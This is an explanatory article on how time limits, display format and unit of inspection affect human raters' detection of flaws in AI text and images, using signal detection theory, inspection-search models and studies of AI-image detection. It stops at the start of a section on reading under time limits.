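# How Display Format and Review Speed Affect Which Flaws Human Raters Catch in AI Output

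## What it means for a rater to catch a flaw

Human raters judge the output of AI systems. They include paid annotators, experts such as lawyers and programmers, and volunteers who vote on public comparison sites. Developers use their judgements to rank models and to train new ones. Raters miss some flaws, and which ones they miss depends partly on how long they look, how the output appears on screen, and how much of it they must judge at once. Few experiments have varied those conditions with AI output, so much of the evidence comes from perception science and from older research on factory inspectors, who also miss defects.

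### The rater's job

In a rating task, a rater reads a prompt and one or more outputs, then fills in a form. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, based on internal documents. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses. Hundreds of people do this work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites another document, according to which as many as ten thousand contractors or more work on OpenAI's projects, and some of them check the others' ratings.

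Rating forms vary widely. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of automated evaluators for AI agents, raters saw two conversations, chose the one that better fitted a single named criterion, and marked their confidence as 0, 50 or 100. They had to ignore everything else, so the correct choice could be a conversation that failed its task. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave an overall preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first scored each response alone on qualities such as factual grounding and format, then compared the responses side by side.

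Raters often work against a timer too. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, recalled reviewing generated output on a platform that passed a task to someone else once the expected time ran out. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of those who work to an "average estimated time", more than half felt that it is often too short to do the task accurately. This finding reflects workers' opinions rather than a count of errors, and it comes from organisations that campaign for these workers.

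Time limits vary widely. Raters of Google's former chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The expert raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026) were instructed to try to stop at 20 minutes, though some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages. Reading a whole document of that length in 20 minutes would leave less than 12 seconds per page.

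Many of these judgements go into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls the dominant method for aligning language models with human preferences. Once a model has learned to predict text, raters rank several of its outputs by some criterion. When more than one rater ranks the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how raters would score any output, and adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In both cases, the model learns from what raters reported, which may not match what was in the output.

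A rater can miss a flaw only if some standard makes it a flaw. Coyne separates raters who supply evidence, such as whether a statement is true, from raters whose choice settles how a system should behave. Raters in the first group can be wrong about the facts, but for the second group there may be no correct answer to miss. Many real tasks ask for a preference without specifying which role the rater has, and preferences can change over time. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements three days later, they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Some of the reversals may reflect a flaw that the rater noticed on only one of the two days, and some are probably near-ties, but the agreement rate does not distinguish between them.

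### What finding each kind of flaw takes

A rater can catch a surface flaw, such as a misspelling, a broken table, or a hand with six fingers, just by looking at the right part of the output.

An internal inconsistency is a conflict between two parts of a text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, planted such conflicts in research papers. In one example, the speed-up is 2.5× in a paper's opening but 2.25× in its results. Neither number looks wrong by itself, so a reader has to remember the first when they reach the second, or go back and check. In another example, a sentence says that the researchers trained and evaluated on the same data, although the setup section describes separate sets.

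Raters cannot catch a factual error by rereading the output. They must already know the correct fact or check a source. An invented reference, for example, can have a plausible author, a plausible title and perfect formatting. Some developers provide sources to raters. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, raters had retrieved reference notes next to the responses so that they would not judge facts by intuition. In *PADMÉ*, the supporting documents stayed closed until the rater clicked on them, so they could help only raters who already had some doubt.

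Omissions are hard to catch because there is nothing to look at. A contract summary that leaves out the termination clause can read well, and only someone who expects that clause will notice that it is missing. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters had to mark whether each response left out information the task required and whether it leaked anything sensitive. They had the scenario and the user's instruction, so they could at least work out what belonged in the answer.

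Some bugs are easy to miss until someone runs the code. A function can look correct and still crash on an empty list. A patient programmer might find the failure by reading, but running the function on an empty list takes a second and shows whether it crashes.

Polished output makes it easy to skip the checks that take more effort. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. They tended to merge correctness, relevance and groundedness into one impression. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating instruments between rounds, so the shift can't be traced to a single cause. But it is roughly what one would expect if people kept doing the easy checks and dropped the harder ones.

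### Search and decision

Research on industrial inspection divides the job into search, where the inspector's attention has to reach the flaw, and decision, where the inspector has to judge that it is a flaw and worth reporting. A rater's completed form looks the same whether the rater skimmed past a wrong date (a search failure) or read it, hesitated and let it go (a decision failure).

How a rater reaches a flaw in AI output depends on the kind of flaw. A rater reaches a misspelling by reading the word. To reach an inconsistency, the rater has to read both conflicting passages close enough together in time to connect them. To reach a factual error, the rater may have to look for information that isn't on the screen.

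Search alone can change how many flawed responses a rater reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater reports 90% of the flawed responses whose flaw she reaches and wrongly reports 10% of sound responses. If she reaches every flaw, she reports 90% of the flawed responses. If she reaches only half of the flaws, the other flawed responses look sound to her and she reports 10% of those, so her total falls to 50% even though her judgement is as good as before.

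Viewing time, display format and the unit of inspection all affect these steps. A rater with more time can search more of the output. Chatbots usually stream their text, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it, while a static display shows the whole output at once. A rater reading streamed text cannot skip ahead to parts that have not yet appeared. The unit of inspection is the piece of output on which the rater makes one judgement. It may be a span (a marked stretch of text, from one word to several sentences), a single sentence, a whole response or a long document. With a larger unit, the rater has to search more text before giving a single answer, and that answer has to cover more.

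### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

To compare display formats and review speeds, researchers need two measures of detection. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the rater reports as flawed, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items reported as flawed. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a rater who rejects every item scores 100%.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that every item gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Sound items give varying amounts around a low average, flawed items give varying amounts around a higher one, and the two ranges overlap. The rater reports a flaw whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Two numbers then describe the rater:

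d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages. When d′ is zero, the rater cannot tell flawed output from sound output. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. A rater with a positive c needs a lot of evidence before reporting a flaw. A negative, or liberal, c means the rater reports flaws on little evidence, which raises both hits and false alarms. Sensitivity and criterion can change independently. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that, in experiments on people, changing the rewards for different answers shifts the criterion but does not change the observer's sensory capacity.

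In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) showed 153 people 20 images each, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or AI-edited, with no time limit or feedback. Some images were edited with standard inpainting, in which a model replaces one region of a photo. The usual software re-renders the whole picture, which slightly alters the parts outside that region too. For a harder set of edits, the researchers pasted the original pixels back everywhere outside the replaced region.

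| | Standard edits | Edits with original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 63.8% | 56.2% |
| False alarm rate (real photos) | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| d′ | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| c | 0.11 | 0.21 |

For the standard edits, z(63.8%) is 0.35 and z(28.4%) is −0.57, so d′ is 0.35 + 0.57 = 0.92. For the harder edits, z(56.2%) is 0.16, so d′ is 0.73. The values of c follow from the same rates and are higher for the harder edits. Participants had no occasion to become more cautious for those edits, because they saw the images in random order and nobody told them which kind was coming. In the model, their cutoff stays 0.57 standard deviations above the average real photo. c rises because it is measured from the midpoint between the average real photo and the average edited one, and that midpoint is lower for the harder edits, which gave less evidence.

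Participants flagged 56.2% of the harder edits as edited, but only 28.4% of the real photos. Had they been unable to see any difference, they would have flagged about 28.4% of the harder edits too. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 56.2% as only 6.2 points above chance and say that people were close to guessing. That seems too harsh, because 50% is the guessing rate for someone who calls half of all images edited, and these participants did so much less often when the photos were real.

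The opposite mistake is to treat a rise in hits as better detection. Suppose a warning that fakes were everywhere had led the participants to call 45% of real photos edited. With d′ still at 0.73, their hit rate on the harder edits would have risen from 56% to about 73%, well above their actual rate on the easy ones, but they would have been no better at telling edited photos from real ones. So an interface that makes raters more suspicious can look like an improvement to anyone who counts only the flaws caught. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a real case, with AI models as the overseers, of a 99% hit rate alongside a 58% false alarm rate. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1, which is respectable, and a c of about −1.3, which is extremely liberal. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, an overseer would catch about 86% of the errors and wrongly reject about 14% of the correct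 items.

Both d′ and c depend on search as well as decision. When the invented rater above reaches only half the flaws instead of all of them, her d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.28 and her c rises from 0 to 0.64, although she is no more reluctant to report what she sees. The formulas also assume that the evidence from flawed and sound items varies equally widely, an assumption that often fails in memory experiments. The photo study pooled all its participants' answers, so its d′ describes the group, and pooling people with different cutoffs usually makes d′ somewhat too low.

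A rater may score a hit without finding the flaw. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also records "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects a faulty item and names the requirement it violates. The photo study shows why this measure might be useful for people too. Nebioglu and colleagues looked separately at images in which the edit lay away from the most eye-catching part. On portraits, restoring the background cut the hit rate from 70.6% to 55.1%. On indoor scenes without faces, it made almost no difference (57.9% against 57.3%). Some participants had apparently noticed a slightly distorted face and correctly answered "edited" without finding the edit.

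## Why more inspection time finds more flaws, and when it stops helping

People can examine only a small area at a time, so an inspector who stops early leaves part of the object unseen. Researchers on industrial inspection have used this limit to develop formulas for the share of flaws an inspector finds in a given time, for things like aircraft parts and fruit. Applying these formulas to raters of AI output is an inference, which is safer for misspellings than for invented references.

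### How inspectors search

An inspector's eyes jump from point to point and take in nearly all their information during the rests between jumps, called fixations. Drury and Watson (2002), in *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put the rate at about three fixations a second. During each fixation, the inspector can detect a flaw only if it lies within an area around the point of gaze called the visual lobe. The lobe is smaller for a faint flaw on a cluttered background than for a flaw that stands out.

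Suppose that a page consists of 90 patches, each the size of one visual lobe. One patch contains a flaw, and the inspector always notices it when looking there. A systematic inspector never looks at the same patch twice, so 90 fixations cover the page, which takes 30 seconds. If T is the time needed to cover everything, the chance of having found the flaw by time t is

P(t) = min(1, t/T)

A random inspector keeps no track of where she has looked. Each fixation has a 1 in 90 chance of landing on the flaw, and the chance of missing it n times in a row is (89/90)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−n/90). At three fixations a second, this gives

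P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) is the average time needed to find the flaw, here 30 seconds. After 15 seconds the systematic inspector has a 50% chance of having found the flaw and the random inspector 39%. After 30 seconds the figures are 100% and 63%. The random inspector is still only at 86% after a full minute, because more and more of her fixations land on patches that she has already checked.

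In general, the search time is τ = t₀A/(aq), where t₀ is the length of a fixation, A the area to search, a the area of the lobe and q the chance of noticing a flaw inside the lobe. The search time doubles if there is twice as much material, or if the inspector notices the flaw only half the time, instead of every time, when looking straight at it.

Real inspectors' searches fall somewhere between systematic and random. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats systematic search as the upper bound on performance and random search as the lower bound. According to Drury and Watson, circuit board inspectors' eye movements look very random, while aircraft inspectors' eye movements are somewhat systematic. Random search is the usual model for both groups because it predicts detection rates well even when the search is partly systematic.

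### Which flaws a time limit removes

Some flaws take longer to find than others, so a time limit affects them unequally. Suppose that a rater needs an average of 10 seconds to find a surface flaw in a response, 40 seconds to find an internal inconsistency and 180 seconds to find a factual error, which she has to look up. These values are invented. The random search formula then gives the following detection rates:

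| | 30 s | 60 s | 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface flaw (τ = 10 s) | 95% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Internal inconsistency (τ = 40 s) | 53% | 78% | 99% |
| Factual error (τ = 180 s) | 15% | 28% | 63% |

A rater given 30 seconds instead of 180 catches 5% fewer surface flaws, nearly 50% fewer inconsistencies and about 75% fewer factual errors. If the three types of flaw are equally common, surface flaws rise from 38% to 58% of the flaws caught, while factual errors fall from 24% to 9%. Anyone who judged the model by the 30-second reports would conclude that its main problems are spelling and formatting.

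Cutting inspection time from 60 seconds to 30 lowers detection of inconsistencies by 25 percentage points but detection of factual errors by only 13, because the rater was already missing most factual errors at 60 seconds. Reaching 95% detection takes about three times τ, which is half a minute for the surface flaw and nine minutes for the factual error.

These percentages describe search only. Suppose that the rater, like the invented one in the previous section, reports 90% of the flaws she reaches and also reports a flaw in 10% of the responses where she has found nothing wrong. With 30 seconds per response, her sensitivity (d′) is then about 2.4 for surface flaws, 1.3 for inconsistencies and 0.5 for factual errors. Her judgement is the same in all three cases, but she would score well on a test of surface flaws and poorly on a test of factual errors.

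*The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time* (Pasternak, Lidror and Engel, 1989) measured a shift of this kind in an Israeli packing house. Oranges moved along roller tables at a constant speed, and the researchers varied the inspection time by changing how many oranges they supplied. Half of the defective oranges had serious defects that made them unfit for sale, and half had slight ones. The researchers had marked the fruit with a dye visible under ultraviolet light so they could count the defective oranges that the four experienced inspectors missed. The inspectors did not know they were being tested.

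| Inspection time per 1,000 oranges | Serious defects caught | Slight defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 min | 46.4% | 13.6% |
| 6.9 min | 58.8% | 21.1% |
| 9.7 min | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| 13.9 min | 72.1% | 37.5% |

The inspectors removed 3.4 seriously defective oranges for every slightly defective one at the fastest pace, and 1.9 at the slowest. Pasternak and colleagues fitted an exponential curve for each kind of defect and found that detection rose about a third as fast for slight defects as for serious ones. They assumed that decisions took negligible time, partly because only 4% of the rejected fruit was sound. But hurried inspectors may still have seen some slight blemishes and let them pass, so the gap between the two columns may not be entirely due to search.

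### The best time to stop

Random search never reaches certainty, so at some point the inspector has to give up. Suppose that a response contains a flaw with probability p, that catching it is worth v, and that each second of the rater's time costs c. (This c is a price and has nothing to do with the criterion of signal detection theory.) A rater who searches for t seconds gains, on average,

pv[1 − exp(−t/τ)] − ct

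One more second of search adds about (pv/τ) exp(−t/τ) in expected catches and costs c. The gain shrinks as the search goes on, and the rater should stop when it has fallen to c. Solving for t gives the best stopping time:

t* = τ ln(pv/(cτ))

Drury and Watson apply the same reasoning to aircraft inspectors. They count the full search time even when the inspector finds the defect early. A rater who can stop as soon as she finds a flaw should therefore search slightly longer than they calculate before giving up.

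Suppose that each kind of flaw occurs in 10% of responses, a catch is worth $10, and the invented rater's time costs one cent a second, or $36 an hour. For surface flaws, the best stopping time is 10 × ln(10), or 23 seconds, and she catches 90% of them. For inconsistencies, it is 37 seconds, and she catches 60%. For factual errors, the formula gives the logarithm of a number below one, which is negative, so the best time is zero. Even the first second of searching costs more than its expected return unless a catch is worth more than $18. At $50 a catch, she should search for about three minutes, which would find 64% of the factual errors.

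This calculation treats each flaw as a separate search. If the rater looks for all three flaws in a single reading, the gains add up and the best stopping time (at $10 a catch) is 59 seconds. She then catches 28% of the factual errors, although searching for them alone would not pay. Raters probably can't look for everything at once without slowing down. The literature review in the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) notes that people generally search more slowly for one of several targets than for a single one, though extensive training may remove the difference.

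According to Drury and Watson, people tend to choose stopping times as the formula implies, looking longer when flaws are likely or important and stopping sooner when time is expensive. The formula can therefore describe the pressure on a rater as well as the ideal stopping time. A rater paid a flat fee per response earns less per hour the longer she looks, while the developer benefits from the flaws she catches. Unless someone checks her work, the stopping time that is best for her may be far shorter than the one that is best for the developer.

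The simple formula leaves out false alarms and assumes the inspector knows p. Some later models are less restrictive. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) covers several types of fault at once, in both self-paced and machine-paced inspection. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* (2007) allows the number of defects to vary.

### When more time does not help

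Drury and Watson call a task resource-limited if people do it better with more time, and data-limited if they don't. Visual search is resource-limited. Their example of a data-limited task is judging by eye whether a visible patch of corrosion is bad enough to report. A brief look gives the inspector all the information available by eye. The inspector can still improve the decision by switching to a different task, measuring the patch with a ruler and comparing it with a written standard.

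A rater who reads that a treaty dates from 1951, and has no idea when it was signed, is in the same position. The earlier example assumed that she could look things up, which is why her detection of factual errors kept rising with time. If she has no access to sources, and recognises only three in ten of such errors from memory, the curve has a ceiling:

P(t) = 0.3 × [1 − exp(−t/τ)]

Once she has spent three times τ, her detection rate is 28.5%. Doubling the time again takes it to 29.9%.

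Many inspection tasks have both limits. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger studied 416 airport screeners who judged whether X-ray images of bags contained a bomb. They fitted the answers with a curve that rises and then levels off, where the rise represents the resource limit and the plateau represents the data limit. Screeners without a special training program took an average of 9.1 seconds to spot a bomb, compared with 5.7 for trained screeners, yet they detected far fewer. The extra time did not make up for not knowing what a bomb looks like on an X-ray. These were two separate groups of screeners, so some of the difference may have existed before the training.

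Radiologists reading chest X-rays notice obvious cancers almost every time within a quarter of a second, but they miss some subtle ones however long they look. In some experiments, they were about as accurate after four seconds as with unlimited time.

More time can also lead to more false alarms. Drury and Watson report that false alarms rise along with detections as inspectors spend longer on each item, and the observations radiology residents make late in a search are more often false alarms than real findings. The FAA's literature review reports the opposite, that inspectors reject more items, both good and bad, when their time is limited. The effect may depend on the task and on what inspectors think the consequences of a mistake will be.

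### What happens when people inspect faster

In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), Drury described seven studies. The results were similar whatever product the inspectors examined, which gives some reason to expect a trade-off between speed and accuracy in new kinds of inspection too. Theoretical models only partly explained the results.

Researchers can measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy in two ways. In the fixed-time method, they show each item for a set time, ask for an answer, and repeat this with other durations. In the search-to-completion method, people search until they find the target, and researchers use the recorded times to calculate the share of targets found by each moment. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, tested both methods on twelve practised people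 using a computer-generated search task. Only one of fifteen comparisons between the methods showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce, but a study of twelve people could easily miss a moderate difference.

Search to completion needs far fewer trials, which would be useful in studies of raters. But it requires people to search until they find the flaw, and raters at work stop when they think they have done enough. People may also search differently when they know time is short. According to the FAA's review, they move their eyes less and try to take in a wider area at once. In that case τ changes with the time limit, and a curve measured without time pressure would give the wrong prediction.

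Drury and Watson show how much of a time limit can go on things other than looking. In data from steelworkers who inspected bars for defects, the best-fitting curve was

P(t) = 1 − exp(−(t − 1.33)/1.45)

with t in minutes. The first 1.33 minutes per bar went on other activities, such as handling the bar and marking defects. With two minutes per bar, the curve predicts that an inspector finds 37% of defects. If the factory cut the other work by a minute, the same two minutes would yield 68%. With eight minutes per bar the saving would hardly matter, because detection would be about 99% either way.

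Raters have similar overheads, such as reading the prompt and writing a critique, so a short time limit leaves them little time to search for flaws. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* points out that some interventions improve both quality and throughput, even though a person who works faster on the same task should become less accurate.

The FAA's own experiment looked at inspectors who set their own pace. Twelve airline inspectors worked through ten tasks, most of them on a retired Boeing 737, and took as long as they considered normal. In one task they looked for cracks next to rivets in panels that imitated fuselage joints, with 117 cracks long enough to be visible. Time was a poor guide to performance:

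| Inspector | Time | Cracks reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 5 (slowest) | 95 min | 57 | 4 |
| No. 2 | 60 min | 22 | 3 |
| No. 7 | 30 min | 69 | 2 |
| No. 10 (fastest) | 15 min | 37 | 6 |

Time may still matter. Inspector 7 may simply have been better than Inspector 2, and might have found still more in an hour. Comparing different people mixes the effect of time with the effect of skill, and across all the tasks, inspectors who took longer did tend to do better. The videotapes are more informative because they showed whether an inspector paused to examine a rivet or moved straight on, which let the researchers separate search from decision. Drury and Watson report that, for eleven of the inspectors, search succeeded about 60% of the time on average, so they moved past about 40% of the cracks without stopping for a closer look, even though they were free to keep looking.

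The best evidence from radiology comes from having the same people read at different speeds. In a 2015 pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They had 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at the faster speed. Five readers are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the result cannot be explained by slower readers being more careful people.

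*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) examined 254 errors from a hospital's records. In 190 of them the radiologist failed to see the abnormality, and in 64 the radiologist saw it but misread it. Radiologists read faster on the shifts when they missed an abnormality (6.01 cases an hour) than on the shifts when they misread one (5.03). This fits the idea that rushing interferes more with finding abnormalities than with interpreting them. However, the study had no correctly read cases for comparison, so its data cannot show that faster reading led to more errors overall.

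A small study that did include such cases found no effect of speed. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that CT scans with a discrepancy had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 for control scans. Difficult scans probably take longer and also produce more errors, which could hide a real increase in errors from faster reporting.

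Software review is closer to what raters do, since reviewers have to read and understand the material. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after accounting for each developer's ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines of code an hour or less, developers found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. That rate allows at least 18 seconds per line, far more than it takes to read one. The developers chose their own speeds, so differences between programs may explain part of the effect. They also already knew the code, unlike raters, who see the material for the first time.

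### Where reading differs from visual search

The random search formula assumes that a rater may look anywhere at any moment, but readers mostly start at the top and work down. If a rater reads at a steady pace and runs out of time two thirds of the way through, she misses every flaw in the last third, even those she would have noticed at once, so a flaw's position matters more than its type. If she skims the whole response instead, the subtle flaws will probably be the first she misses, as in the three-flaw example. The search formulas can describe either habit but cannot predict which one raters will adopt. Finding out requires timed experiments on AI output.

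An internal inconsistency involves two passages rather than one place on the page. If a rater reaches each passage by an independent random search with the same τ, the chance that she has reached both is

P(t) = [1 − exp(−t/τ)]²

This curve rises much more slowly at first. When time is very short, doubling it nearly quadruples the chance that a rater reaches both passages, but at most doubles the chance of reaching a flaw in one place. Short time limits may therefore reduce detection of inconsistencies more than the 53% in the three-flaw table suggests, even without counting raters who forget the first passage before they reach the second.

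For factual errors, checking a source is more like the fixed 1.33 minutes per steel bar than like scanning a surface. If a check takes 90 seconds and the rater has 60, she cannot finish it, so the smooth curve's estimate of 28% is too high. A rater who already knows the right answer needs only enough time to read the sentence. Averaged over many raters, the detection rate could therefore rise quickly at first, level off, and rise again once the first checks are complete.

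The search model fits omissions worst, because missing text has no location and no visual lobe. Extra time helps if the rater uses it to list what the answer should contain, but probably not if she only rereads the answer.

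## What time limits do to people judging AI images and text

The most extensive evidence on viewing time and AI output comes from images. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues ran a public website where visitors judged whether pictures of people were real photographs or AI-generated. The whole project collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 visitors about 1,083 images. The findings on viewing time come from the main phase, between February and June 2024, when 37,568 visitors gave 539,749 answers about 599 images.

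### Accuracy after one second and after twenty

Of these 599 images, 149 were real photographs and 450 were generated with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly or Stable Diffusion. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 pictures and kept a selection that did not look artificial at first glance. They also excluded from the analysis any image that visitors identified correctly more than 90% of the time.

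Each visitor first judged five images without a time limit. From the sixth image on, the website randomly assigned a display time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no time limit. It showed visitors the limit in advance, and the countdown started when they clicked to reveal the image. After each answer, it showed them the correct one.

| Display time | AI images called AI | Real photos called real | AI images on which visitors did no better than guessing |
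|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 72% | 72% | 43% |
| 5 s | 77% | 77% | 30% |
| 10 s | 80% | no clear change | 25% |
| 20 s | 82% | no clear change | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | no clear change | 17% |

Kamali and colleagues describe the last column both as images that visitors identified at rates below chance and as images with rates consistent with guessing. The second description fits the other figures better. If visitors had scored below 50% on 43% of the AI images, they would have needed to average about 89% on the rest, even though they saw each image for only one second and the easiest images had been removed.

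Increasing viewing time from 1 second to 5 made visitors better at the task without making them more inclined to answer "AI". The share of AI images they called AI (hits) rose from 72% to 77%, while the share of real photos they called AI (false alarms) fell from 28% to 23%. Sensitivity (d′) therefore rose from about 1.17 to 1.48, and the criterion (c) stayed at zero. Between 5 and 20 seconds, hits rose another five points and false alarms hardly moved, raising d′ to about 1.65. These values are approximate because they pool many people and images.

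The benefit of each extra second shrank quickly. Accuracy on AI images rose by about 1.3 percentage points per second between 1 and 5 seconds, 0.6 between 5 and 10, and 0.2 between 10 and 20. The search formula predicts this flattening, but it also predicts that people eventually find every flaw. Visitors with unlimited time still mistook 18% of the AI images for real ones. Some may have stopped looking early, and others may have looked straight at the flaw without recognising it.

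Accuracy on real photographs levelled off sooner, probably because no detail can prove that a camera took a picture, whereas a sixth finger can prove that it is artificial. Raters checking a sound response may also level off early, because they find no flaw on a quick read and further reading only confirms this. Longer viewing did not raise the false alarm rate here, although Drury and Watson report that it does in some inspection work.

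### Flaws that need a closer look

Kamali and colleagues sorted the visible flaws in AI images into five types:

- Anatomical flaws are errors in bodies, such as extra fingers, a neck that is too long, or two people's limbs merging.
- Stylistic flaws affect the look of the picture, such as waxy skin, very soft hair or lighting like a film still.
- Functional flaws are objects that could not work or that people are using wrongly. Examples include a guitar with slack strings, a backpack strap that melts into a jacket, and meaningless lettering on a shirt.
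- Violations of physics include shadows that point in different directions and a mirror image that does not match the face in front of it.
- Sociocultural flaws are scenes that conflict with customs or history, such as swimsuits at a funeral or soldiers in the wrong uniform.

Members of the team then labelled the flaws in the 218 AI images that visitors had correctly identified as AI less than 80% of the time. After one second of viewing, visitors were right about 60% of the time for images with stylistic flaws, 59% for those with anatomical flaws and 55% for those with functional flaws. After five seconds, accuracy rose to 63% for both stylistic and anatomical flaws and 60% for functional flaws.

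When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% for images with functional flaws and by 11% for each of the other two types. If these are percentage points, functional flaws went from the hardest of the three types to detect to the easiest, at about 73%. If they are relative increases, the three types ended up nearly level, at 65% to 67%. Either way, a short display time reduced detection of images with functional flaws the most.

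Kamali and colleagues suggest that viewers miss functional flaws because these often lie away from the main subject and because noticing them takes some familiarity with the object. In one picture of a tennis player, the body and skin had no obvious problems, but the racket was lopsided, its strings were slack and the pattern on the shirt broke up. Only 54% of answers identified the picture as AI-generated. A viewer who only glances at the face will miss these flaws, and noticing the slack strings also requires knowing that they should be taut.

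For some images, more viewing time reversed the majority verdict. Kamali and colleagues show three AI images that 38%, 44% and 27% of visitors identified as AI-generated after one second. With 20 seconds, 65%, 82% and 70% did. They chose these images to illustrate the effect, so the gains are much larger than average.

The types of flaw are harder to compare because one image could have several. The average image had about 1.6 types, so a visitor could recognize a picture with a slack guitar string as AI-generated from a flaw in the fingers instead. Visitors' written comments suggest that this happened often. About 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional flaws, although functional flaws were slightly more common than anatomical ones in the labelled images. The comments also covered easier images, and an AI model sorted the comments into themes, so their percentages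 are only roughly comparable with those for the labelled images.

Only 20 of the labelled images violated physics and only 12 had sociocultural flaws, too few to analyse by viewing time. This is unfortunate because these types most resemble the flaws that are hard to find in text. A mismatched reflection is like an internal inconsistency, and a wrong uniform is a factual error.

The percentages may not apply directly to raters, because visitors only had to decide whether a picture was real, not mark its flaws. They could answer correctly because the picture felt artificial, without being able to say why. A rater working for the developer of an image generator already knows the picture is AI-generated and has to say what is wrong with it, which could take longer.

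The images were also unusually good for their time. In a second phase, Kamali and colleagues reused 39 of the prompts to generate 482 new pictures, without picking out the best. The original hand-picked pictures were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. Raters who see unselected output from the same generators would see more glaring flaws, so a short time limit might reduce their accuracy less. But generators have changed since 2024, and if newer ones make fewer glaring errors, a larger share of the remaining flaws will take a long look to find.

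### When people choose their own pace

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, December 2025) reported a smaller test with a newer generator, Midjourney v7. Pavão took real photographs of men and women from a web dataset, used their captions as prompts, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 images each, 165 people said whether each image was real or AI-generated. They had no time limit and spent an average of 7.3 seconds per image.

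Pavão's participants were right 53.76% of the time (55.76% for real photographs and 51.78% for AI images). Their d′ was about 0.19, compared with 1.17 for visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website after one second. Something other than time must therefore explain the difference. Pavão used a newer generator and matched the AI scenes to the real ones. Kamali and colleagues' visitors also learned the right answer after every image, which may have taught them what to look for.

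In Pavão's experiment, slower answers were more accurate, and fast ones were close to random. People with higher scores also tended to take longer over a session. Pavão plotted the distributions of response times for correct and incorrect answers, found that the two curves crossed at about 15 seconds, and concluded that people need deliberate inspection to beat chance. If each curve covers the same total area, though, as density curves normally do, the crossing marks the response time at which accuracy equals the overall average of 54%. In that case, answers slower than 15 seconds were more accurate than average, but the crossing does not show where accuracy first rose above 50%.

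The extra time also may not have caused the better answers. The slower participants may have been more careful people, as with the aircraft inspectors who set their own pace. In that case, making careless participants wait longer would not improve their answers.

The image can also affect how long people look at it. Someone who notices a strange ear may keep looking to make sure, while someone who notices nothing gives up and guesses. In this case, the flaw causes the longer look. Hard images, like difficult CT scans, can instead hide a real benefit of looking longer.

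Kamali and colleagues avoided these problems by choosing display times at random for each image. Careful people and images with strange ears were about equally common at every display time, so the time limits must have caused the rise from 72% to 82%. Part of the effect may come from people searching differently when they know that time is short.

To predict the effect of shortening a timer, a company needs an experiment that imposes time limits. An experiment without limits shows how long people look when nobody hurries them. With no limit, Pavão's participants answered after about 7 seconds on average, although visitors in the larger experiment were still improving between 10 and 20 seconds. The two experiments used different images, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that removing a time limit may not be enough to make people look longer.

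### Reading under a time limit

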